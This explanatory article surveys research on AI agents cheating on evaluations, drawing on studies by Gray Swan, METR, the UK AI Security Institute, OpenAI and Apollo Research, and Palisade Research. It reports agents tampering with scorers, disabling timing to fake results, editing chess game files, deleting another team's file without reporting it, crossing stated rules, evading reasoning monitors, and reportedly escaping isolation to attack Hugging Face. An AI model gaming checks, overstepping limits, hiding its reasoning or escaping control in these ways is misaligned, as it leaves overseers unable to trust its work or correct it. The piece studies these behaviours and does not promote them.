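Controlled tests are better at catching cheating. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan published results from testing 20 AI models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 25 scenarios and repeated each version of a task five times. Three kinds of behaviour counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

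| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Like sending half the dinner guests home to keep enemies apart, this satisfied the request as worded but probably not what the user wanted.

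The models faced the same scenarios, so the wording of the tasks can't explain why one cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. Most of the gap must come from how their developers built or trained them. The exact rates are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Even an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would do so about eight times in a thousand similar tasks.

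Some cheating looks more like an attack on the test than a misunderstanding. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the right answer for comparison. o3's program found that answer and returned it, after disabling a feature that the system needed to measure the time accurately. The program therefore seemed correct and almost infinitely fast.

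In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated while taking a cybersecurity test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to fool its scorer. According to Faisal, they escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### "Please do not cheat"

If agents cheated because they misunderstood the task, clearer instructions should help. Rogero reproduces METR's results from one test of this. With the original instructions, the model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. Telling it that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, and asking it not to take shortcuts, lowered the rate only to 70%.

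The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for actions that broke the explicit rules of its cybersecurity tests or went outside their scope. All five models it tested cheated, though it had not prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway. When the institute later asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

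These models understood the rules well enough to mention them, so they were more like the taxi driver than a literal-minded genie. One explanation is that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including successful cheating. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, of what o3 did when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. As training went on, o3 increasingly did what the program rewarded.

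Some cheating is less clear. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Some may have thought that only passing the tests mattered. But the cheating also spread. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

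Developers can look for signs of cheating in the notes that many models write while they work. If they also penalise these signs during training, a model may learn to keep cheating without revealing it in its notes. This check has then become another flawed test that the model has learned to get around through training.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. Task difficulty also seems to matter, since some models that are honest on standard tasks cheat on harder versions.

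In an extreme case, the model can't do the task at all. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told o3 to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. o3 never won a normal game, but in 88% of runs it hacked the game's software, for example by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces. A salesman who demanded the shortest route through a million cities could have the same trouble if the machine couldn't find the route but could edit the list of distances.
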